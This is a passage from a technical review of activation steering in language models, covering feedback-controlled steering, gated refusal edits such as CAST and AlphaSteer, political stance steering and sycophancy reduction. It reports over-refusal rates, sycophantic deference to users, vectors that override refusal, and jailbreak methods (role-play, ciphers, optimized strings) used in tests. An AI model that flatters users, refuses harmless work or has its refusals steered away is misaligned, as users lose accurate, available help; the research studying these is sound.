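Many hidden states have the same target cosine, but some harm the model more than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that least disturbs the directions in which ordinary activations are large. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as their measure of disturbance rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. At equal steering success, their edit kept accuracy up to 20% higher than adding a fixed vector did.

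### Correcting errors from layer to layer

An edit at one layer can also fade or grow as later layers process it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2025) addresses this with PID control, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity such as temperature at a set value. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of the correction.

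The error they measure is a difference between averages. At layer k, eₖ is the mean hidden state of the target examples minus the mean of the source examples, which can already include the steering at earlier layers. The steering vector for the layer is

vₖ = Kp·eₖ + Ki·(sum of all earlier errors) + Kd·(eₖ − eₖ₋₁)

where Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed weights, called gains.

- The proportional term corrects the present error. Used alone it tends to leave a remainder, much as a heater whose output depends only on the temperature gap can't keep a leaky room at the set temperature, because closing the gap would turn the heater off.
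- The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps pushing while a remainder persists. It can also push too far.
- The derivative term responds to the change since the last layer and weakens the push when the error is falling quickly.

If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that, under certain stability conditions, the integral term cancels the part of a constant disturbance that steering can reach, and the derivative term doesn't increase the first overshoot.

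All of this feedback happens while the researchers compute the vectors from training examples. When the edit is a simple addition, PID steering then adds the same offset at a given layer for every prompt. This can bring the average error close to zero, but at any one layer it leaves the spread between inputs unchanged. PID steering is therefore a better way to extract offsets, but it doesn't hold each input at a chosen level.

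In toxicity tests, the PID method lowered toxic continuations to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. Mean matching, also fitted layer by layer, gave 0.68% and 1.21%. The Gemma result is weak evidence of an improvement, since results varied by about 0.2 points between runs and Rodríguez and colleagues reported 0.54% for mean matching on the same model. The improvement on Llama is larger but also noisy. In tests of overriding refusal on five models, the PID vectors did 1.6 to 5.8 points better than plain differences of means. The method has three gains to tune, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing them one at a time, as they did, can miss better combinations.

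Other work does correct the error of the input being processed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer by its matrix of slopes and uses these matrices to steer the current hidden state toward a set level. It reports better results than earlier methods on toxicity, truthfulness and refusal. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) studied language models that write by repeatedly refining a whole draft. It found that adjusting the steering strength according to the unfinished draft raised a measure of the targeted behavior to 16.7, compared with 3.5 for a constant strength equal to the average.

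## Making a model refuse only harmful requests

A strong enough refusal vector, or an edit that sets the level of refusal, can make a model refuse everything. Making it refuse only harmful requests is harder, because the edit must not change the model's other answers, including those to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Researchers call refusals of harmless requests over-refusal.

### A switch with a threshold

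Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, approached this with a gate. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal vector v, which pushes the model toward refusing, and a condition vector c, which helps determine whether to add v:

h' = h + f(s)αv

Here s measures how well the hidden state aligns with c, α sets the strength, and f is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other.

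The refusal vector comes from everyday instructions followed by typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of an answer ("Sure! Let me"). The condition vector comes from 4,050 generated harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, each matched with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca. Each vector is the first principal component of the centered hidden states, the direction along which they vary most.

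To compute s, CAST projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and the projection. Apart from an extra nonlinear step, this equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separate the training prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, the search picked layer 7, and CAST turned refusal on when s fell below 0.048, so the harmful prompts were the ones less aligned with c.

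Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 500 new harmless prompts from Alpaca and 450 new harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, a safety benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts refused before and after the edit.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

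Llama 3.1 8B, which went through safety training, refused 76.2% and 2.0% of the same prompts without any edit.

Condition vectors can also target specific topics, so an operator with one for hate speech and one for legal opinions can make the model refuse requests about either topic. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except the chosen topic, which would suit a medical assistant. This worked better for topics that differ clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

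The low over-refusal in this test may not carry over to other kinds of harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, so the test shows only that the gate handles new examples of a familiar kind. The test also has no dedicated set of borderline questions, and everyday instructions are easy to tell apart from requests for help with a crime.

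### A matrix that acts as a gate

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes the steering vector from the hidden state:

h' = h + λΔh

The goal is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. A single fixed formula would then leave the model's behavior on harmless prompts nearly unchanged and steer it toward refusing harmful ones.

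A null-space constraint enforces the first requirement. Let H_b be the matrix whose columns are the last-token hidden states of many harmless prompts. Then ΔH_b = 0 means that every row of Δ is perpendicular to all of these hidden states, so every row lies in the null space of H_b.

Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have only 4,096 dimensions, so an exact null space probably doesn't exist. They therefore computed H_bH_bᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure how far the harmless hidden states extend in each direction, and treated the smallest 60% as zero. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors for that 60%, P = UUᵀ projects any hidden state onto those directions. Writing Δ as Δ̃P then makes Δh small for harmless prompts, whatever Δ̃ is. They didn't center the hidden states first, so the large average that hidden states share also counts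 as a harmless direction, and P removes most of it.

Regression supplies the second requirement. Let H_m hold the hidden states of 2,000 harmful prompts and let R hold 2,000 copies of r. Δ̃ minimizes

|Δ̃PH_m − R|² + α|Δ̃P|²

where the second term discourages large entries and α (here 10) sets its weight. With X = PH_m, the solution is

Δ̃ = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices without one. No gradient descent is necessary, and fitting the edit to Llama-3.1-8B took 90 seconds.

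The result is simpler than a full matrix suggests. Every column of R is the same vector, so R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Substituting this gives Δ = rwᵀ for a single vector w, and the edit becomes

h' = h + λ(w·h)r.

The edit computes w·h from the activation h and adds that multiple of r. This is the rank-1 form suggested earlier, in which w measures harmfulness and r produces refusal. Two vectors per layer can therefore replace the matrix's 16.8 million entries. The regression finds a w that makes w·h close to 1 on harmful prompts, using only directions in which the activations for harmless prompts have almost no component.

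For example, suppose two harmless prompts have hidden states (4, 0) and (6, 0), and two harmful ones have (5, 2) and (3, 2). Both harmless states lie on the first axis, so P keeps only the second number. Without the penalty, the regression gives w = (0, 0.5), and w·h is 0 for both harmless prompts and 1 for both harmful ones. A new harmless prompt at (7, 0.2) gets 0.1 times the refusal vector, and a disguised attack at (5, 1.2) gets 0.6 times the vector. The later layers determine whether that is enough to cause a refusal.

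Someone still has to choose how many directions to treat as unused by harmless prompts, although the method needs no cutoff to select which prompts to edit. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the directions with the smallest 10% of eigenvalues stopped 82% of attacks and left ordinary performance intact. Raising the share to 99% stopped 99% of attacks, but the average score on harmless tasks fell from 67.1 to 42.1 because w could then use directions that harmless prompts also occupy.

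### The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B

Sheng and colleagues disguised 100 harmful questions with each of seven jailbreak methods, including role-play, ciphers and strings of characters found by optimization. None of these methods appeared in the training data. For harmless tasks, they used general instructions (AlpacaEval), two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM8K) and XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. The utility score is the average over these four.

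| Edit | Attacks stopped | Utility score | XSTest questions answered | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 67.1 | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 30.2 | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |

The fixed vector and CAST have almost the same utility score for different reasons. The fixed vector makes the model refuse nearly every question that sounds dangerous, but the model keeps most of its math ability. With CAST, the model handles those questions well but refuses all the math problems. AlphaSteer stopped 97% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 98% on Gemma-2-9B while lowering utility by less than two points, and CAST again scored zero on math on both models.

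Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, used CAST's own grid search and found nearly the same collapse as Sheng and colleagues. GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it less likely that Sheng and colleagues, who ran the competing methods themselves, set up CAST badly. Both groups measured the condition values and found many math problems on the harmful side of the threshold.

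This doesn't contradict CAST's original results, because the original test included nothing like a set of math problems. Triggering refusal when similarity falls below the threshold may make such errors more likely. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to c, so an unusual prompt can have low similarity without being harmful. The obvious fix to try is adding math problems to the harmless examples before the grid search.

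AlphaSteer's harmless data included 900 math problems, which might have given it an unfair advantage. When Sheng and colleagues removed them, accuracy on Llama went from 46% to 48% on MATH and stayed at 84% on GSM8K. The largest drop on any model was on GSM8K with Qwen, from 95% to 91%. AlphaSteer therefore generalized to a kind of harmless prompt it was not fitted to.

The edit needed a lot of harmless data to make the model refuse only harmful requests. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 91% to 58%, and the utility score fell to 52.9. With 1,000, utility was even worse, while the share of attacks stopped rose to 99.7%. A thousand hidden states can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the edit treats many directions as unused even though other harmless prompts use them. It then adds the refusal vector to those prompts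 too and behaves more like a constant offset.

The fixed vector's 100% may also be unreliable, because the automatic judge could label a reply only as a rejection or a jailbreak, not as nonsense. One published reply that the fixed vector produced for an encoded request is encoded text that decodes to gibberish. Some reported averages also differ slightly from the listed results. CAST's seven results, for example, average 83.1%, not the reported 80.6%. None of these differences changes the ranking.

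A larger limitation of the comparison is that the fixed vector was extracted rather than trained. It was the difference between the model's average hidden states for harmful prompts it refused and for harmful prompts it answered. Trained offsets did far better than extracted vectors in the comparisons described earlier, so the 4.0% on XSTest is good evidence against this vector at this strength but much weaker evidence against constant offsets in general.

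Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful prompts, using the same amount of data. Fine-tuning stopped 68.6% of attacks and lowered the utility score to 56.9. The description suggests that the fine-tuning examples were all refusals. If so, adding good answers to harmless prompts might improve the results.

### Training a constant on both kinds of request

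One could test this directly by training an offset on harmful and harmless prompts together. The backdoor vector described earlier suggests that such an offset could change the model's responses to only the harmful ones.

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *OPIUM*. They took a refusal vector extracted at one layer and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping its length fixed. For harmful prompts, training moved the hidden state at a later layer toward the one the original vector produces, and for harmless prompts, toward the unedited model's. They tested the adjusted vector on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones from FalseReject, a collection designed to provoke over-refusal.

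| Model and edit | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Extracted vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Trained vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Extracted vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Trained vector | 41.0% | 20.3% |

The Llama result is unimpressive because training removed half of the safety gain and restored a little less than half of the lost answers, about what one would expect from adding the original vector at half strength. On Qwen, the trained vector improved both numbers over the unedited model, which a weaker refusal vector would be unlikely to do. But the improvement is about 16 prompts in each set, and training removed most of the original vector's safety gain.

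Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, obtained a more encouraging result with vectors meant for other purposes. Steering toward corrigibility, power-seeking or self-awareness made three models easier to jailbreak. Li and Kasneci used gradient descent to find a direction q to remove from each vector v, giving v − (q·v)q. Training rewarded refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on how much the intended behavior could change and on any rise in refusals of harmless prompts. (They also call their method CAST, but it has no gate and is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' method.)

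On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering, 35.0% with the original vectors and 15.7% with the corrected ones. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 9.0%, 26.8% and 7.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, they were 1.5%, 12.5% and 2.3%, so the corrected vectors did slightly worse than no steering. The tests included three kinds of attack absent from training, and Li and Kasneci report little effect on false refusals. A constant vector can thus make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it refuse indiscriminately.

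Neither study compares its vectors with AlphaSteer or trains one vector per layer on the desired answers. AlphaSteer has the best published combination of defense and utility among these methods, but well-trained constant vectors might match it.

### Adjusting the strength at each token

CAST's gate is either open or shut. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, proposed a graded gate, DSAS, that can modify any steering method T:

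h' = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

If T adds a fixed vector λv, this reduces to h + g(h)λv. A logistic regression at each layer computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the hidden state of the current token. The researchers trained the regression to tell examples of the unwanted behavior from neutral ones, with as few as 32 sentences of each. Since 32 sentences can't constrain thousands of weights, they first reduced the hidden states to five principal components. They also averaged the hidden states over each sentence, because nobody had labeled which words made a sentence toxic.

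DSAS was tested on toxic text, not refusal, but the comparison includes both CAST and AlphaSteer. Each method was used at the strength that gave the least toxic output while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 3%. The table shows the toxicity that remained.

| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
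| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Fixed vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Adding the gate improved the fixed vector on all three models. But the fixed vector without a gate beat AlphaSteer on two of them and CAST on one, so a gated edit is not always better than a constant one. The small training sets may have hurt AlphaSteer, whose selectivity depended heavily on thousands of harmless prompts. Unnecessary edits also matter less for toxicity than for refusal, since making neutral text slightly more polite does no obvious harm, whereas refusing a harmless question does.

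A poor classifier harms a graded gate less than an on/off switch. If the logistic regression can't tell the two groups apart, g stays near 0.5 for every token, and the edit becomes a constant offset at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that DSAS then does about as well as the ordinary steering method it modifies.

The data for another test show how to keep a gate from picking up the wrong feature. The unwanted topic was bananas, and each neutral sentence had the same structure as a banana sentence. For example, "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" had a counterpart about the domestic cat. For refusal, one could pair a request to steal a password with a question about resetting one, so that length, tone and subject don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

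### Refusing with an alternative

A bare "I can't help with that" may be safe but is often less useful than an explanation or a safer suggestion. Kwon and colleagues' method, ALTSTEER, uses a gate and two vectors to produce these more useful replies. They extracted the refusal vector from harmful prompts that the model refused and ones that it answered. The alternative vector is the difference between explained refusals and curt ones, minus its component along the refusal vector.

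ALTSTEER weakens the refusal vector and strengthens the alternative vector as the reply gets longer. At token i of at most T tokens, it multiplies the refusal vector's initial strength by 1 − √(i/T) and the alternative vector's by 1 + √(i/T). With the paper's settings for Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths start at 1.5 and 1.0, reach 0.75 and 1.5 after 128 tokens, and end at 0 and 2 after 512. With the gate switched off, 80% of replies to the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench both refused and offered an alternative under this schedule, compared with 53% when both strengths stayed at their averages.

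On Llama-3.1-8B with the gate on, the share of replies to harmful requests that included an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those alternatives that contained harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so unsafe alternatives went from about 2% of all replies to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already gave safe alternatives in 84% of its replies, and ALTSTEER barely changed that figure, to 83%.

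ALTSTEER's gate averages, over all layers, the cosine similarity between the prompt's last hidden state and the refusal vector. It opens when the average is positive, which means the model already tends toward refusal. This preserved ordinary abilities well, with GSM8K accuracy falling only from 74.6% to 74.3%. But such a gate will tend to stay closed on a jailbreak that has suppressed the model's tendency to refuse. Llama's refusal rate didn't rise on the four harmful test sets, so ALTSTEER is better suited to improving the refusals a model already gives than to making it refuse more often.

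### False alarms, misses and unfamiliar prompts

A gate can open on a harmless prompt or stay shut on a harmful one, and moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. On Llama-3.1-8B, ALTSTEER's gate opened on 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that opened it were harmful. When the threshold was lowered from 0 to −0.1, the gate opened on 96.7% of harmful prompts, but only 64.7% of the prompts that opened it were harmful.

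The second figure also depends on how common harmful prompts are. In this test, a version of the gate that opened on every prompt was right 39.4% of the time, so 39.4% of the prompts were harmful. Given that share, the normal gate's figures imply that it opened on about 2% of harmless prompts. If 1% of a real service's requests were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the gate would open on about 77 of the 100 harmful ones and about 210 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its activations would be false alarms.

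Over-refusal rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on which prompts are used and what counts as an answer. The unedited Qwen2.5-7B answered 97% of XSTest questions in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but it fully answered only 56% of FalseReject prompts in tests by Aravindan and colleagues. Counting partial answers raises the second figure to 95%. CAST did well on borderline questions but failed on ordinary work such as math, so a useful test includes both.

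Prompts unlike the training data can cause both kinds of error. Developers can find such errors before deployment by excluding whole categories from training, such as code, fiction, another language or one family of jailbreaks, and testing on those. Conversations need a separate test. When Kwon and colleagues put a harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request, their gate opened on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the exchange.

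When a gated model still answers a harmful request, the gate may have stayed shut or the refusal vector may have been too weak. The simplest way to tell is to run the same prompt with the gate forced open. If the model now refuses, the gate missed the prompt and needs better examples or a different threshold. If it still answers, the problem is the vector, its strength or its layer, and improving the gate won't help. When the model refuses a harmless request, the equivalent test is to force the gate shut. If the model still refuses, the refusal comes from the unedited model.

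Some published results allow a rough version of this check. AlphaSteer stopped 63% of the cipher attacks on Llama, while a fixed vector along the same direction stopped all of them. The fixed vector works like AlphaSteer's edit with the gate always open, so low values of w·h probably explain most of the difference, although the two edits may have differed in strength. Qwen2.5-7B refused 25% of one kind of role-play attack both with and without CAST, probably because the gate never opened on those prompts.

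Graded edits make this harder, because a weak measurement and a low strength have the same effect. Against one attack that scrambles the characters of a request, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of attempts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. A test at 0.4 alone would have suggested that the edit couldn't detect the attack. Raising λ also multiplies whatever the edit adds to harmless prompts, so each increase requires measuring over-refusal again.

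## Changing the side a model takes

Steering can also change which side of a question a model takes. An operator may want a model to argue for one fixed side, to stop deferring to its users, or to argue against whichever side it would normally choose. These requests seem similar but need different edits.

Suppose a coordinate measures how strongly an answer supports side A. To make the model always argue for A, an edit only has to raise this coordinate, so adding a constant offset may be enough. An edit against deference has to lower the model's agreement with users who are wrong, but not with users who are right. An edit that reverses the model's side has to lower the coordinate when the model would support A and raise it when the model would oppose A. A constant offset can't do this at the layer where it is added, because it changes the coordinate by the same amount for every input.

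### Always taking the same side

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward conservative or liberal answers. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads and picked the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) that best separated conservative from liberal texts. They then added a vector to each selected head's output, equal to the direction between the two class means multiplied by a fixed strength. These vectors are the same for every prompt, but they enter each layer before the MLP, so they aren't quite constant offsets in the sense used here.

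The researchers measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate their agreement with 62 propositions. In English, the model's average position moved the intended way under all 11 wordings of the prompt, in both political directions. The same vectors, computed from English texts, also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

The main side effect was unusable answers, such as refusals and irrelevant replies. The table gives the average number of these per test at the strength used for the main English result.

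| Language | No steering | Toward conservative | Toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered toward liberal answers in Turkish, the model gave a usable answer to fewer than half of the propositions, while steering the other way did no damage. An operator should therefore check every language and both directions separately. The test measures only how much the model agrees with each proposition, so it doesn't show how well the steered model would argue a case.

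A prompt may be enough to make a model argue a given side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and the authority of AI. Asked for the strongest argument for a given side, every model argued either side at close to full strength, and its arguments showed almost no trace of the side it chose when forced to pick one.

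### Testing both sides of a topic

Studies of sycophancy often measure only how much a steering vector reduces it. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), for example, steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations, including a drop from 57.0% to 25.3% in one test of Qwen3-8B. But a model that disagreed with everyone would also get a low sycophancy score.

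*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for sycophancy by having users state both sides of each topic in separate conversations. The 25 topics range from matters of taste to settled facts. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it has a fairly stable preference for books. It agreed 100% of the time that cats are better pets than dogs and 95% of the time that dogs are better pets than cats. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which it did on seven topics.

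The steering vector was the average hidden state at layer 8 before answers that disagreed with the user, minus the average before answers that agreed. Adding twice this vector cut agreement by 88.9% on the sycophantic topics and by 14.3% on correct facts, such as that the Earth is round. Agreement before steering was similar, at 93.2% on the sycophantic topics and 95.7% on the facts. The 95.7% figure matches the average for five of the six factual topics. It seems to leave out the fact that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the unsteered model agreed with only 55% of the time. Over all six topics, agreement with correct facts fell by 20%.

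A test that used only false statements would have missed this damage, because the model hardly ever agreed with those in the first place.

The vector was far from specific to sycophancy, and its effect on a topic depended strongly on how readily the model agreed with both sides. Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates for each topic and found a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect, and of 0.84 on 12 new topics. As in the refusal example, the answers that changed may simply have been closer to the threshold. Buchan similarly suggests that the measure may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is. Comparing the hidden states' average positions along the steering vector would test this explanation more directly, but the published measurements don't include them. They do include the length and spread of the hidden states, which were similar for the two kinds of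 agreement.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the vector. The prompt in the main experiment described the model as a friend having a casual conversation. Buchan compared this prompt with a neutral one and one that asked for an expert's honest assessment, using three sycophantic topics and three facts, with the vector at half its earlier strength.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with correct facts |
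|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

Changing the prompt removed nearly all the sycophancy and left agreement with the facts at 100%. The vector did the most harm under the neutral prompt, where it had almost nothing to correct. These figures come from only ten samples per statement, but they are a good reason to try another prompt first and to test a vector in conversations that don't need it.

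### Why a readable difference went unused

Buchan also checked whether the hidden states at layer 8 distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement. For each kind, Buchan found the ten directions along which the hidden states varied most, then compared the two sets using Grassmann similarity, which is 1 if they span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when Buchan split the same hidden states at random, so the two kinds of agreement occupy partly different subspaces. But about as much of the steering vector lay in the sycophantic subspace (31%) as in the factual one (33%).

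Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from the hidden states even when it can't be controlled by changing them. For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state measures agreement and the second is −1 for sycophantic answers and 1 for factual ones. The agreeing examples are (2, −1) and (2, 1), and the disagreeing ones are (0, −1) and (0, 1). Subtracting the agreeing average from the disagreeing average gives the vector (−2, 0), which lowers sycophantic and factual agreement alike by 2. The second number separates the two kinds perfectly, but it cancels out of the vector because each group contains one example of each kind.

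A gate on the second number could restrict the vector to sycophantic answers. Without a gate, the vector's effect can differ between sycophantic and other answers only through later layers, and Buchan did not fit the vector to produce that difference.

The evidence for separate subspaces is also weaker than it looks from the figures. The sycophantic answers came from 14 different prompts about subjects such as pets and drinks, and the factual ones came from 6 about subjects such as science and history, so the separation may partly reflect the difference in subject. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to 4 bits. On Mistral-7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too small a change to test what else the method affected.

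### Constant vectors that spare correct agreement

Better contrast data can produce a more selective vector. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which a user claims either the right answer or a wrong one, on arithmetic and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew. They extracted separate vectors for sycophantic agreement (repeating a wrong claim), genuine agreement (repeating a right one) and flattery.

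In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25. Steering became selective from about layer 20. Averaged over all layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and each of the other two behaviors by at most about 1 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

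Layer 8, which Buchan used, may therefore have been too early. But Buchan's vector also lacked specificity at layer 16, so its contrast data are at least as likely to be the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from making models more sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the vector to increase sycophantic agreement because the unsteered models almost never repeated a wrong claim on these easy questions. Reducing existing sycophancy could be harder. On a more difficult set of questions, where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation half the time, the vector still changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behavior.

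Vectors made without sycophancy data can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ready-made vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. On questions about philosophical opinions, these vectors achieved on average 68% of the effect of a CAA vector built to reduce sycophancy on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. With the skeptic or judge vector, Qwen still responded correctly to all 16 claims in a set of true and false ones, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, so some of the effect there may have little to do with the vectors' direction.

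It is easy to find a direction that looks predictive but fails on new questions. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, looking for a direction that predicts whether a model will drop a correct answer when a user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a difference-of-means direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.53 on questions left out of the extraction. With several hundred conversations, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 and 0.55 for the two models. Both were below the 0.70 that Aamir and Bin Adil had set as the minimum for trying an intervention, so they did not test steering.

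### Accepting justified corrections

An edit that reduces sycophancy should preserve the model's agreement with correct facts and its willingness to change a wrong answer when someone corrects it. If a test contained only bad advice, an edit that made the model stubborn would appear to cure sycophancy.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters factual questions and then expressed doubt about their answers. Without steering, 42.6% of Gemma-3-4B's answers were correct after the challenge. Fixed vectors added to selected attention heads raised this to 53.6%, compared with 46.9% for a vector added to the residual stream. On Llama-3.2-3B, the head vectors raised accuracy from 37.2% to 49.3%, while the residual-stream vector reached only 39.0%. A probe on Gemma's residual stream had identified sycophancy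 with 99.6% accuracy, so this is another case in which good detection did not lead to good steering. (The training conversations appear to include the second answer, which would make detection easier.)

The head vectors don't seem to have made the models much less likely to correct a wrong first answer. The published accuracies and sycophancy rates imply that Gemma corrected a wrong first answer on about 12% of all questions without steering and 18% with it. For Llama, the share fell slightly, from 12% to 11%.

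Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a less favorable trade-off. They compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also followed the reliable source much less often (27% against 98%). When the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts and, on two open-weight models, with steering, the two rates tended to fall together. The drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

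Their own steering vector did badly. They extracted it from prompts with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, and added it only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share of answers that gave way to the user only from 57.4% to 55.0% on the main test. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. Both changes were small on Qwen2.5-7B.

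Setting 1,000 weights to zero reduced sycophancy more, lowering the same rate on Llama to 37.5%. But it also made the model less responsive to reliable corrections, even though Shapira and colleagues had chosen the weights using only examples of sycophancy. They did not test an offset trained on both unsupported claims and reliable corrections, which might work better.

### Reversing the model's own position

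Reversing a model's position requires knowing what it is, so Pradhan and colleagues asked each model six times to choose between two opposing answers to a question. In separate conversations, a user presented the question, leaned toward one answer and asked for help thinking it through. Two other language models scored the replies from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score always meant the reply favored the model's own side.

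The model answered each question twice, once for each user leaning. The average of the two replies' scores measures the pull of the model's position, and half their difference measures the pull of the user's. Scores of +4 and −2, for example, give pulls of 1 and 3. On public policy, Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, with an average pull of 0.30 from its own position and 3.04 from the user's. A linear probe on its hidden states still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

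The direction they steered along, u, represents the model's agreement with the user. It runs from the average hidden state when the model disagrees to the average when it agrees, and Δ is the distance between those averages along u. The edit, applied at two layers and at every token, is

h' = h − y·kΔ·u

where k sets the strength and y is 1 if the model agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. Suppose the model favors side A.

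| The user leans toward | y | Push | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Away from agreement | Moves toward B |
| B | −1 | Toward agreement | Moves toward B |

A constant push away from agreement would produce the right change in the first row but the wrong one in the second, where it would strengthen the case for A. The model would contradict every user instead of switching sides.

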